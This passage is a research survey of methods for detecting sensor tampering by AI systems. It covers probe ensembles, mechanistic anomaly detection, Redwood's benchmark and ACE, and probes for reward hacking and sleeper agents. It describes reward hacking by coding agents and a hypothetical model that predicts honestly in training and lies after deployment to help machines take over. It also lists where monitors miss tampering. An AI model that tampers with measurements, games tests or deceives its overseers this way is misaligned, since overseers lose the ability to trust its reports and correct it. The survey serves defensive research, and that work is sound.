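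Roger and colleagues compare the techniques with three baselines. They fine-tune one model on trusted cases alone to predict whether all the measurements are positive. They fine-tune a second model on all cases to predict the measurements, hoping it will be less confident about fake positives. For the third baseline, they freeze the second model and train a linear probe on its activations, using only trusted cases. This is the kind of candidate truth probe an ensemble would contain.

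A probe trained on the true labels, which the other techniques lack, gives an upper limit on their performance. Fine-tuning the whole model on those labels gives a looser limit, since the model may learn to compute things it did not compute before.

### Four techniques for finding fake positives

Probing for evidence of tamper uses cases where the measurements conflict. If the shine is 5 but the printout lists no diamond, overseers can tell that something like tampering occurred. The technique trains a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones and leaves out all other untrusted cases. Because the probe never trains on a fake positive, it can detect one only if the predictor represents successful tampering in much the same way as failed tampering.

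This technique uses disagreement among sensors rather than among truth probes, as an ensemble does. It does not need a probe that already tracks the truth, but it needs many examples of botched tampering. The diamond data provide plenty, with about 3,000 conflicting cases and 2,000 fake positives in each training set. An AI system trained to avoid suspicion might produce very few. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering, or developers could train a copy of the system in a safer environment with a weaker penalty for conflicting measurements.

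Evidence probing failed on one variant of the stories, in which the text states whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering. The probe apparently learned to predict whether overseers would notice tampering instead of whether it had occurred, which is another case of the human simulator problem. Training an entire new model on the same comparison worked much better, with some versions reaching AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95.

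Dirtiness probing resembles anomaly detection. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, without labels showing which untrusted ones are fake. In the diamond data, four out of five of the untrusted positives that the probe learns to flag are real. The technique still works if fake positives are more unusual than real ones. Like the offline detectors for quirky models, it learns from the untrusted cases.

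The probe reads the activations at the point where the model predicts whether all the measurements will be positive. Roger and colleagues chose this point because they wanted to detect anomalies that affect the prediction, and they thought the choice might matter a great deal. Using this point brings the technique somewhat closer to mechanistic anomaly detection, but the probe still does not test how the model reaches its prediction.

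Probing after concept erasure rules out one candidate before looking for another. Real and fake positives have the same measurements, so a probe that only tracks the measurements cannot tell them apart. The technique calculates the difference d between the average activations of untrusted cases with all measurements positive and those of the other untrusted cases. It then removes this direction from every activation vector z:

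z′ = z − (z · n)n, where n = d / ‖d‖.

On the untrusted set, no linear probe can recover from z′ whether all the measurements are positive. The researchers then train a probe on the trusted cases using only the information left in z′. This method resembles Burns's proposal to search for truth-like features one at a time, but it produces a single score and does not flag disagreement between candidates.

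Erasing information about the measurements also erases some information about the truth, because the two usually agree. If the diamond is gone whenever a measurement is negative, the correlation between measurement and truth in the untrusted diamond data is about 0.82. With equal numbers of real and fake positives, it would be about 0.58, so erasure would do less damage. This may explain why concept erasure overtook the other probes when Roger and colleagues raised the share of fake positives.

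Exclusion fine-tuning comes closest to the reasoning behind mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose the predictor separately computes whether the diamond is present and whether each sensor has been fooled, and predicts a positive measurement if either is true. The technique retrains the predictor on the individual measurements in all cases, but it does not train the overall prediction on untrusted cases where every measurement is positive. The overall prediction might then still depend on whether the diamond is present but no longer on whether the sensors have been fooled.

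The technique had an AUROC of 0.89 on the diamond data, but probably not because of its intended mechanism. When Roger and colleagues dropped the excluded cases from training altogether, they got 0.90, so continuing to train on those cases' individual measurements did not help. The intended mechanism also fails if the model combines its individual predictions to get the overall one, because nothing then disconnects the fooled sensors.

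### How close the techniques came

Evidence probing was the best technique on every data set except the functions:

| Data set | Best result | Compared with the baselines | Compared with a probe trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Evidence probing, 0.93 to 0.95 | All four techniques did better | At most 0.07 lower |
| Stories | Evidence probing, 0.86 | The three probing techniques did better | Clearly lower than a nearly perfect score |
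| Edited texts | Evidence probing | Evidence and dirtiness probing did better | Clearly lower |
| Functions | A simple baseline | No technique did better | Much lower |

On the diamond programs, an appendix by Roger and colleagues reports AUROCs of 0.93 for evidence probing and 0.91 for dirtiness probing. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, cite the original evidence probing result as 0.95. When they repeated the experiment, they obtained 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories, up from 0.86 in the original. They suspect that random differences in training the measurement predictor caused the change. If so, a single run is weak evidence of how well the technique will work on another predictor.

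Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how close the diamond results came to the upper limit, a probe trained on true labels. When describing their results, they write that no technique came close to this probe, and Redwood's blog summary, *benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, makes the same claim about all the data sets. But a table in the paper lists four techniques as coming close on the diamond programs, and in the discussion they write that performance there almost matched the limit.

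The AUROCs support the table, at least for the best technique. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so evidence probing was at most 0.07 below the limit in the original experiment and at most 0.015 below it in the repeat. Exclusion fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.89, could have been as much as 0.11 below the limit.

Even a small gap in AUROC can matter. Suppose the scores of real and fake positives follow normal distributions with the same spread, and overseers want to catch 95 percent of the fakes. They would also flag about a third of the real positives with an AUROC of 0.93, but only about 8 percent with 0.985.

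Overseers also have to choose a threshold without true labels. Roger and colleagues modeled the scores of all positive cases as a mixture of two normal distributions and treated the lower-scoring one as the fakes. They aimed to miss 5 percent of fakes and missed 3.8 percent with evidence probing and 3.5 percent with dirtiness probing. The method needs enough tampered cases to form a recognizable group, and it could fail if different kinds of tampering produced several groups.

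The diamond detectors caught tampering about as well in programs built from actions left out of training as in programs built from familiar ones. Replacing the code's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters also made little difference, which suggests that the models relied mainly on patterns in the data rather than prior knowledge of Python. The detectors did worse on smaller models trained on little code, where results depended heavily on which actions the researchers had left out.

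The results on the stories show the risk of relying on a single truth probe. Probes trained only on trusted stories had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake positives as more genuine than real ones. Some feature that separated success from failure in the simple stories evidently had the opposite association in the harder ones.

The models had trouble predicting the measurements on the last two data sets, where their AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.84, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for the diamond programs and the stories. A model that predicts the measurements poorly may not represent the tampering behind them, so the poor detection results on these two data sets are weaker evidence against the techniques.

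### The harmless tampering left out of the test

The diamond results do not cover tampering that doesn't change the outcome. Suppose the robber in the second program takes nothing. The diamond is safe and the measurements would be positive anyway, but the protector has still rigged them. Roger and colleagues removed such cases from the set used for scoring by excluding any real positive in which at least one measurement would have stayed positive if the diamond had been missing.

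They did this because overseers could use either a diamond detector or a tampering detector to remove the incentive to tamper, so they did not want to penalize either. But these are the cases where the two kinds of detector should disagree, since a probe that tracks the diamond should pass them and a detector that reacts to rigged measurements should flag them. The benchmark therefore cannot show how the techniques differ on harmless tampering or how many false alarms it would cause. Such cases made up about half of the generated data, and the researchers kept them in the training set.

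### Training classifiers to disagree about tampering

Daniels and colleagues ran the most direct test of deliberate disagreement on these data sets. Their method, ACE, trains two classifiers that share one network, and both must fit the trusted cases. ACE also trains them to disagree more confidently, but only on the untrusted cases where they are already most likely to disagree.

For tampering, the researchers allowed the two classifiers to disagree only when the first predicts a good outcome and the second a bad one. The first should then learn to follow the measurements and the second the truth. Unlike Lee and colleagues' DivDis, this setup needs no new labels to identify which classifier follows the truth.

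ACE also avoids some of the false disagreement that DivDis encourages by pushing classifiers toward independence. In the untrusted diamond programs, all the measurements are positive in 50 percent of cases, while the diamond is safe in about 40 percent. Two independent classifiers with these rates would disagree on

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5,

or half of all cases. The measurements and the truth actually disagree in only 10 percent.

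Averaged over eight runs, ACE came within 0.01 of evidence probing on the diamond programs and clearly beat the baselines on the stories. DivDis beat the baselines on both sets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories. Neither method used the measurements from the untrusted set. Daniels and colleagues therefore suggest that deliberate disagreement could help with an AI system careful enough never to leave traces of failed tampering, since evidence probing would then have nothing to learn from.

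However, ACE needs an estimate of how often the classifiers should disagree. The researchers set this to at least 10 percent, close to the true rate of fake positives. If only one untrusted case in 1,000 involved tampering, the same setting would train the classifiers to disagree on about 99 untampered cases for each tampered one. In tests on images and text with other misleading correlations, a version that assumed at least 50 percent disagreement did poorly when the true rate was lower.

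Daniels and colleagues propose raising the assumed rate until the error on held-out data starts to increase. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderately strong one on photographs, but they used information about the correct answers to decide how much of an increase to tolerate. They also warn that classifiers can learn to disagree based on unrelated features. The shift from easy to hard cases makes this more likely, because the untrusted cases differ from the trusted ones in many ways besides tampering.

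### Tampering as a kind of weak supervision

Later in 2023, Redwood researchers compared their task with weak-to-strong generalization, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker supervisor. A team at OpenAI had studied this problem by fine-tuning strong language models on the answers of small ones. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the Redwood researchers argue that tampering should be easier to handle than supervisor error in general, because overseers can tell the outcome from the measurements unless someone interferes with them. Overseers therefore do not have to correct for errors that occur without tampering.

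Two further regularities might help. Failed tampering may leave evidence, which evidence probing tries to use. The measurements may also agree for different reasons in real and fake positives, which exclusion fine-tuning tries to use. The OpenAI team had relied mainly on the broader hope that a model represents the truth more prominently or consistently than its supervisor's errors. The Redwood researchers doubt that this holds for models trained on human writing or on measurements that are often wrong. They concede that they have no precise definition of the structure their own techniques need, so they cannot tell for certain whether a given data set has it.

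One objection in the discussion of the post is that an AI system trained against a detector would learn to avoid detection as well as to avoid tampering. A sufficiently capable system might get more reward from avoiding detection. A defender of the approach replies with the hope that tampering looks so different inside the model that a fixed detector would keep recognizing it. The 2023 experiments cannot settle this, because researchers wrote the tampering themselves or had GPT-4 generate it, and no AI system was trying to evade the detectors.

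### Coding agents and their tests

Software tests are sensors too, and a coding agent can make them pass without solving the task. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in an unintended way. Several studies in 2026 looked for signs of reward hacking in models' activations.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studies three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Instruct, Llama 3.1 and Falcon3). The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model entirely on ordinary instructions and another entirely on examples from a data set called School of Reward Hacks. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions' activations, using features from sparse autoencoders. They tested it on further versions whose training data contained 5, 10, 50 or 90 percent reward hacks, and compared its judgments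 with those of GPT-4o, which saw only the models' outputs.

This monitor needs a model that is known to hack, whereas the two strategies for detecting sensor tampering have to work without examples of successful tampering. The classifier might also respond to other differences between the two data sets, such as topic or style. Testing it on mixed versions helps check whether it detects hacking in unseen models, but does not fully separate hacking from these other differences.

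*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to separating truth from measurement. Researchers gave a model a fixed set of programming tasks with finished solutions, including honest solutions, hacks and ordinary failures. They classified the solutions by two rewards, an exploitable proxy and a "gold" reward that represents real success. A robustly honest solution scores at least 0.8 on both.

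The researchers then looked for separate directions in the activations corresponding to whether the solution is correct, whether the proxy will reward it, and reasoning about exploits. One check uses solutions that the model rates as correct but expects the proxy to score poorly. These should activate the correctness direction more strongly than the proxy direction.

If a model represents a solution's correctness separately from its likelihood of passing, a conflict between these two internal judgments could serve as a flag. A solution judged incorrect but likely to pass would be the coding equivalent of a fake positive. However, the study's stated goal is to track and influence these judgments during training, not to classify individual hacks.

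Studies of coding agents can use labels that the SmartVault's overseers lack. For *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking while a model writes code, a human annotator audited the labels, using a language model to help read the code. Such an audit works when a person can recognize a hack by looking closely. For a detector trained on audited hacks to also catch hacks that nobody can recognize, the two kinds must look similar inside the model. Evidence probing makes the same assumption about failed and successful tampering.

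## Which cases each method catches or misses

Probe disagreement compares the answers of candidate truth probes, while mechanistic anomaly detection compares the processes behind a model's forecasts. Anomaly detection can therefore flag a case even when all the probes give the same answer.

Disagreement requires at least one candidate that tracks the truth on the case in question, and anomaly detection requires a clean trusted set and a usable explanation of the model's behavior on it. Overseers may not have these. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that current tools can show which learned features are active on an input. They do not show which mechanisms, made up of the network's weights, are at work. Overseers might not need to understand a mechanism in depth if they can tell when an unusual one is active. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that was effective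 across all their models and tasks.

The table assumes that anomaly detection has the explanation it needs. In every case, the model's output indicates that the diamond is safe. Verdicts marked with a dagger follow from the definitions of the methods, and the others come from the Alignment Research Center's published arguments.

| Case | Probe disagreement | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| Theft behind faked cameras, with a direct translator among the candidates | Catches it | Catches it |
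| The same theft, with no candidate that tracks the truth | Misses it | Catches it |
| A fake diamond swapped in between frames | Catches it if a candidate tracks what is on the pedestal† | Catches it |
| An atom-perfect replica swapped in between frames | Catches it only if a candidate tracks the original diamond† | Catches it |
| Faked cameras, but the diamond is safe | Passes it† | Flags it† |
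| Tampering already common in the trusted set | Probably misses it† | Misses it if the rate exceeds the allowance for bad reasons† |
| A rare but innocent cause | Passes it if the candidates generalize well† | May raise a false alarm |
| Tampering that the model itself cannot distinguish from safety | Misses it | Misses it |
| A clever new defense that stops a robber | Passes it if the candidates generalize well† | May raise a false alarm |
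| A model that behaves well in training and lies later | Catches it if one candidate tracks the truth and another tracks the model's answer† | Catches it if the change counts as a new mechanism, which is disputed |

### Theft behind faked cameras

Suppose a thief replaces the camera feed with a recording and takes the diamond. An ensemble of probes flags the theft if it contains both a direct translator and a human simulator, but misses it if it contains only human simulators.

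Anomaly detection can catch a diamond theft hidden by a recording even when every probe is wrong. In the Alignment Research Center's account, the diamond normally appears on camera because the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Once the recording starts, the camera no longer captures that light. Experiments with quirky models give this some support, since detectors could distinguish two ways of answering even when both gave the same answer.

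However, mechanistic anomaly detection can also miss tampering. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, Ramana Kumar imagined a predictor whose circuits behave like a rule that objects persist, but only on the trusted cases. On a new input, the same circuits might predict that the diamond will stay in place even though someone has swapped it. The explanation of the prediction would still apply even though people's reason for believing the prediction no longer held.

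Christiano replied that he could not see how this would happen. The attribution rule would still flag the input if some smaller part of the explanation covered the trusted cases but not this one. He asked for a concrete example of what the thief does and which circuit would handle both the real diamond and the deception. Kumar's scenario remains possible but has no worked example, and Christiano's answer relies on a notion of explanation that nobody has made precise.

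### Errors that every candidate shares

All the probes in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, especially if they learned from similar data. In Jayabahu's experiments, probes fitted on cases where a model was supposed to be truthful sometimes tracked the prescribed answer instead of the truth. Jayabahu compares this with an earlier finding that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements is mixed up with a direction that depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

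Jayabahu advises fitting truth probes on both compliant and deceptive examples when labels exist. Overseers can write as many negated statements as they like, but they have no labeled examples of tampering that fools them. To follow the advice, they would have to use failed or staged tampering and hope that the probes generalize.

A capable predictor could also mislead candidates with very different designs. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that trains a small model of its own while it works, perhaps to simulate how the objects in one room interact. This inner model may represent the missing diamond differently from case to case, so a reporter would have to learn a new translation each time. The reporter might do this by searching for an inner reporter that answers as a human would, which would produce a human simulator inside the reporter.

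Christiano and colleagues thought ensembles and related measures might work in practice for simpler predictors, but expected them to "almost certainly break down" for large enough models that carry out this kind of optimization internally. Anomaly detection would have a similar problem, because its explanation would have to cover inner models that did not exist when overseers prepared the explanation.

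### A fake diamond and a perfect replica

If a thief swaps the diamond on the pedestal for a glass copy between two frames of video, a candidate probe that tracks what is really there outputs "missing". A human simulator outputs "safe" because the video shows no change, so the disagreement exposes the swap.

An atom-perfect replica is harder for probes to catch because it is a real diamond. A probe that tracks whether the vault contains a diamond correctly outputs "safe", and only a probe that tracks whether the original diamond is still there would output "missing". In ordinary trusted cases, either both facts are true or neither is, so training does not determine which one a probe learns. Overseers could separate the two by openly swapping one real diamond for another in some trusted cases and labeling the original as missing.

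Anomaly detection flags both kinds of copy, since in each case the image stays the same only because the thief made the replacement match. Christiano and colleagues made the same point in 2021 using the example of someone replacing a chair with an identical one. It would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks unchanged because nothing happened to it, even though people might argue about what counts as the same chair, particularly if it is swapped one small piece at a time.

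Ordinary maintenance can also change why something looks the same. When people replace a ship's planks over many years, the ship keeps its appearance because they choose similar planks. A detector that looks for such changes might therefore flag a routine repair if the trusted set contained no repairs.

### Tampered sensors and a safe diamond

Suppose a plan keeps thieves out with a strong lock and also replaces the camera feed with a recording. Probe disagreement doesn't flag the plan, because a direct translator and a human simulator both answer "safe". Anomaly detection does, because the image comes from the recording. These results follow from the definitions. Redwood Research's tampering benchmark cannot test them because it excludes such cases from scoring.

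If overseers care only about this diamond on this occasion, the anomaly flag is a false alarm. But accepting the plan would leave them with a camera that would show a safe diamond during any later theft. Anomaly detection is therefore better for protecting the sensors themselves. Probes are hard to train for that purpose because the answer to "Did someone tamper with the camera?" is the same in every trusted case.

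Both methods could miss tampering that has not yet taken effect. For example, a plan might install software that shows a recording only if the diamond disappears from view. While the diamond is in place, the image still comes from light reflecting off it, so the usual explanation accounts for the whole image. The probes also agree that the diamond is safe.

Anomaly detection may wrongly flag honest improvements, because they can also change how the sensor readings are produced. Filan asked Mark Xu about an AI system that makes electronics more reliable, or keeps the people who watch the screens healthy and alert. Xu was not sure whether a detector would flag such help, and suggested as a baseline that humans design all sensor upgrades themselves.

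Xu gave the example of adding a sixth camera to a vault that has five. The detector's account of a safe diamond would refer only to the original five, so the AI system would ignore the new one when choosing plans. Overseers could use the five old cameras to confirm that all was well, collect a new trusted set with six cameras, and start again with that set. They would lose this check if they replaced all the cameras at once.

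### Tampering in the trusted set

Undetected tampering in the trusted set gives probes wrong labels to train on. Suppose 50 of 5,000 trusted cases contain perfect fakes that people have labeled "safe". A direct translator answers "missing" on those 50 and scores 99 percent, while a human simulator scores 100 percent. Overseers who keep only probes that score at least 99.5 percent would discard the direct translator, which could catch the next fake. A 98 percent threshold would keep it, but training would still push every probe toward reproducing the wrong labels.

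Christiano and colleagues argue that the tolerable error rate depends on how many examples it takes to train an honest reporter. If 10,000 are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is acceptable, because the training set will probably contain no errors.

They also suggest ways to find or avoid mistakes. Developers could train an AI critic to point out how a human judgment might be wrong, then leave out cases where the human is no longer confident. Developers could also look for the training examples that most affect the reporter's answers in situations where a human simulator and an honest reporter would disagree. If a handful of examples pushes the reporter toward the human simulator, developers can check or remove them.

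Anomaly detection can miss tampering if tampering becomes part of what counts as normal. The attribution rule avoids this only if ε, its allowance for bad reasons, exceeds the rate of tampering. However, a larger ε causes more false alarms from rare good mechanisms.

Filan and Xu discussed how overseers could know that a trusted set is clean. Xu suggested starting with a policy whose weights are still random. Such a policy cannot carry out a coordinated attack on the sensors, so if the diamond appears on camera, it is almost certainly there. Overseers could then ask whether the diamond appears for the same reason when a trained policy chooses the actions. Xu said the matter was complicated and that he did not fully understand it.

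### A rare but innocent cause

Suppose lightning cuts the vault's power and backup lamps come on for the first time. The diamond is safe and looks safe, so a direct translator and a human simulator agree. Probe disagreement causes a false alarm only if another candidate probe relies on something incidental, such as the usual lighting. Anomaly detection may flag the case because the new lamps are part of the reason the diamond is visible.

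Whether the explanation covers an unusual case depends on how broadly it describes the usual mechanism. "Light reflects off the diamond" covers the backup lamps, but "light from the main lamps reflects off the diamond" does not. Filan raised the case of an AI journalist that encounters its first attempted coup. Xu replied that a good detector should treat this as the usual process if the AI still looks at the camera footage and writes down what it sees, but that the process has changed if the AI begins to invent events.

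A military commander who faces a mutiny has to think about a problem that never came up before. Filan doubted that any description would be broad enough to cover this reasoning and narrow enough to exclude an AI system that behaves well until it can take over. Xu called the objection "extremely valid".

In preliminary tests on image models, Keenan and colleagues' method detected both backdoors and images unlike the trusted ones. They count detecting unfamiliar inputs as a success because it is part of their goal, but in the SmartVault it could cause false alarms. In one image classifier, backdoored, manipulated and unfamiliar images formed separate clusters. Reviewers might be able to sort flagged cases by cluster if they already had examples showing what each cluster meant.

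### A fact the model does not know

Neither method can recover information that is absent from the model. Suppose a robber fakes the footage and the predictor does not represent the robber at all. It predicts a safe diamond for its usual reasons, so anomaly detection flags nothing, and a probe that reads its beliefs perfectly also outputs "safe". Christiano worries less about predictors that are wrong, because developers can train them on what really happened. But in this example the prediction matches the faked footage, so developers don't discover the mistake.

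The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a stranger possibility. A predictor might forecast the results of tampering correctly and still have no way to distinguish tampering from safety. The post's example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, one picks a smaller number a at random and checks whether

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n),

which means that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes. Almost every other number fails for some choice of a, but a few, known as Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a coincidence: 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its prime factors, all divide 560.

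In the analogy, a prime corresponds to a safe diamond, and passing the Fermat test corresponds to reassuring footage. Suppose people ask an AI system for a large prime with some unusual property, and the system can check for primes only with the Fermat test. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number, which passes the test but isn't prime. The system would have found this number without ever representing whether it is prime.

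Both methods would fail on a predictor like this because there would be no efficient way to distinguish safety from tampering. Training could not produce a probe or an honest reporter that made the distinction, and anomaly detection could not make it either. Christiano concludes that any approach would then have to use some other property of tampering. One option is to build sensors such that fooling them is harder than protecting the diamond.

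There are stronger tests for primes, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which checks for square roots of 1 other than 1 and −1. These can't exist modulo a prime. For example, dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561, which means 561 is not prime. But someone who knows the Fermat test has no obvious way to derive this one from it, and mathematicians found such tests only in the 1970s.

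Christiano knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms lead to the same result and no known efficient method can tell them apart. He still gave only about a 20 percent chance that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The lack of a known counterexample is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially while "distinct mechanism" has no precise definition.

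Kumar objected that the claim behind the approach may be true by definition. If "the model knows about the theft" just means that the usual explanation fails, then the detector could never miss a theft the model knows about. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano answered that people can test the claim without defining knowledge, by looking for a trained model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors even though no explanation separates that plan from normal behavior.

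### A clever defense

The most serious false alarm for anomaly detection is a good plan that works in a new way. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post lists three routes to a diamond that looks safe:

- Nobody tries to steal it.
- Someone tries to steal it, and a clever defense stops them.
- Someone steals it and tampers with the sensors.

Christiano believed his method could probably distinguish the clever defense from tampering. But it might also distinguish the defense from an undisturbed vault. If the trusted set contains no robbery attempts, the defense and the tampering are both new reasons for the diamond to look safe, and the detector may treat them as equally suspicious.

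The defense never operates in the trusted set, so an explanation that leaves it out still accounts for all the trusted behavior. Under that explanation, the theft on the new input would succeed. The explanation therefore can't account for the diamond looking safe, and the attribution rule flags the input. The rule flags tampering for the same reason.

Trusted cases in which simple defenses stop robbers would help more if the explanation grouped all defenses together than if it treated each kind as a separate mechanism. Filan imagined an AI system that has always protected the diamond by building walls, until the devil appears and demands to play chess for it. Xu agreed that winning the game was probably a different mechanism. It is unclear how different a defense has to be to be flagged. An unfamiliar lock might be enough, or it might take something as outlandish as the chess game.

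One of Christiano's three reasons to pursue the approach anyway is that a system limited to familiar mechanisms can still do things no human could. It might coordinate thousands of actuators in a pattern nobody understands, so that no robber ever reaches the vault. The diamond would appear on camera because nobody had disturbed it, which is also why it appears in the trusted set. How much such a system can do depends on how the predictor represents the plan and its effects.

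Another reason is that flagging unfamiliar situations for closer oversight may be enough in some applications. Xu described a routine in which overseers approve every mechanism from training, inspect anything new, and add it to the approved list if it proves harmless. This suits a system that rarely needs to do things people don't understand. It works badly for the SmartVault, where people want the AI system because they cannot judge its plans. Christiano wrote that eliciting latent knowledge requires success in unfamiliar situations. He considered the most important reason to be a possible repair that uses two sensors instead of one.

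Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Research Center's post, argued that in the typical important case, people want something to happen for an unusual reason. If people ask for a cure for a cancer that nobody has cured, no trusted case shows a patient recovering for "the normal reason", so every successful drug would look like an anomaly.

Christiano answered that the test should apply to why the patient appears healthy on camera, not to why the patient is healthy. The normal reason for appearing healthy is that a healthy person is in front of a working camera. Vaniver had anticipated this answer and thought it might work for patients, but perhaps not for designs such as a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that would collect a star's energy. People have never seen a working one, so there is no normal reason for one to appear on a screen.

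This answer describes the right goal but gives no way to reach it. A detector with a single sensor has one chain of causes to examine, which runs from the drug to the patient's health and then to the image. Christiano conceded that "the normal reason for this reading" cannot pick out the point in that chain where novelty stops being acceptable. He was more confident in his choice of research problem than in his proposed repair. He thought the problem was hard and useful even without unfamiliar plans, and that researchers were unlikely to learn much about such plans before solving the simpler version.

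Probe disagreement has an advantage on strange but safe plans because of how it is defined. When a clever defense keeps the diamond safe and the footage shows it as safe, a direct translator and a human simulator both output "safe". The ensemble then passes the plan unless another candidate flags it.

A badly chosen trusted set could easily produce such a candidate. Suppose the diamond was gone afterward in every trusted case where a robber entered the vault. A probe that tracks "a robber entered" would then fit the data as well as one that tracks "the diamond is missing". When a clever defense traps a robber inside the vault, this probe outputs "missing" and the ensemble rejects a good plan. Adding a few trusted cases in which a simple defense stops a robber inside the vault would eliminate the probe. Overseers can't anticipate every such coincidence, but they can easily remove each one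 they find by adding ordinary, checkable examples.

### A model that behaves well and defects later

In the cases so far, the predictor made honest forecasts and any deception came from the plans. A model could also deceive its developers directly. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a video predictor that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. During training, it predicts accurately because it concludes that this will help it survive. After deployment, it gives false predictions whenever they would help machines take control.

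Christiano hopes that the mechanism differs between training and deployment even if the same parts of the model produce its predictions in both. In training, the predictions vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to report them honestly stays fixed. After deployment, the predictions vary because the model's strategy varies. A detector that picked up this change could flag the first lie. Developers could then shut the model down and retrain it on that case, unless even a brief shutdown or a single failure would be catastrophic.

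One objection is that the model's motive may be the same during training and afterward. If the model always does whatever best serves its long-term goal, then it is honest in training and betrays its developers later for the same reason. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's post, Vikrant Varma raised the related problem that deceptive reasoning is among the causes of the model's good behavior in training, so a complete explanation of that behavior already includes that reasoning.

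Christiano's reply to Varma also answers much of the objection about motives. Suppose the model chooses between telling the truth and betraying its developers, and in training it always chooses to tell the truth. In their explanation of the model, overseers can replace this choice with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for all the trusted behavior. When the model later hides a theft, the simplified explanation predicts an honest warning, but the model falsely reports that there was no theft. The detector flags this mismatch even though the model's motive never changed.

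The objection is therefore strongest when the model's decision already varied during training. If the model told small, unnoticed lies in 3 percent of trusted cases and ε is 1 percent, replacing the decision with a constant would leave more behavior unexplained than ε allows. The detector would have to accept the strategic calculation as normal, so it could miss a later betrayal that came from the same calculation. This is another case of contamination in the trusted set, because some of the trusted cases already contain lies.

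In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner wondered whether the detector would have to be a second AI system, which might itself need a detector. Christiano replied that the main steps are to find an explanation and then find a part of it that fails on the new input. A computer can efficiently check a solution to either problem, so overseers would not have to trust whatever found it. This requires a formal definition of explanation, which he did not yet have.

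Truth probes could catch a deceptive model more directly. In training, what the model represents as true always matches what it reports, so some probes may learn to track the truth and others the report. These two kinds of probe give different answers when the model lies, and the disagreement flags the lie. The method misses the lie if every probe tracks the report.

Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. It built the probes from simple pairs of text, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no". The probes worked well across several models, triggers and training methods because the models represented their coming defection prominently in their activations. The experiments left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would also represent its defection prominently.

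Haralambiev (2026) argues that some misaligned models would show no inner conflict for a probe to detect. Such a model, called a "fanatic", believes that its harmful behavior is good, unlike a "liar", which knows that its behavior is harmful and hides it. Haralambiev offers a proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, fanatics are hard to detect with probes.

This is a serious problem for probes that look for signs of deception or guilt, but it matters less for a probe that tracks a plain fact. A fanatic that considers theft virtuous still has to keep track of where the diamond is to steal it, so a probe for "Is the diamond missing?" could work on both the fanatic and the liar.

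## Combining the two methods

Probe disagreement misses a theft if none of the candidate probes detects it, and mechanistic anomaly detection may reject a good plan because the plan works in a new way. Combining the methods is worthwhile if each can make up for the other's errors. The simplest combination feeds the readings of many truth probes into an anomaly detector. Mallen and colleagues tried this on their quirky models, which answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and follow a faulty rule when it contains "Bob".

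### An anomaly detector built on probes

Each layer of a quirky model has its own linear probe. For every question, the probe outputs log-odds, which are 0 if it rates "true" and "false" as equally likely and further from 0 the more confident it is. A model with 32 layers so produces a list of 32 numbers per question. Mallen and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the lists from Alice's easy questions. The suspicion score of a new question is the Mahalanobis distance of its list from that distribution.

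Across seven ways of training the probes, the average AUROC for distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's ranged from 0.90 to 0.95. Detection was nearly perfect on most question sets but weaker on capitals, authors and SciQ, where the models behaved more similarly for Bob and Alice.

An alternative is to read a probe's answer directly. The best probes used two sets of activations, one with "true" added to the question and one with "false". On Bob's hard questions, they separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.79. Probes trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers for Alice scored 0.87 on her hard questions. Direct reading thus recovered about 75 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

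The table compares the two uses of this type of probe. It leaves out capitals and authors because the gap there is too small to give a meaningful percentage.

| Question set | Share of the gap recovered by reading one layer's probe | AUROC of the anomaly detector using all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere | 92% | 0.995 |
| Sentiment | 92% | 0.94 |
| Multiplication | 88% | 1.00 |
| Implication or contradiction | 86% | 0.98 |
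| Addition | 81% | 0.99 |
| Squaring | 75% | 0.999 |
| Modular addition | 73% | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 49% | 0.991 |
| SciQ | 40% | 0.75 |

The detector's average of 0.95 and a probe's 0.79 measure performance on different tasks, so the higher figure does not make the detector better. The probe has to determine which statements are true, while the detector only has to recognize that the model is answering as Bob. These tasks can differ greatly. On subtraction, the probe recovered only half the gap, but its readings still formed a pattern that almost never occurred on Alice's questions.

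Some of that pattern may be disagreement between probes at different layers. Middle-layer probes usually matched the correct answer, even when the model gave Bob's answer. Later-layer probes sometimes matched the model's output instead, so the two kinds of probe can conflict on Bob's questions but not on Alice's.

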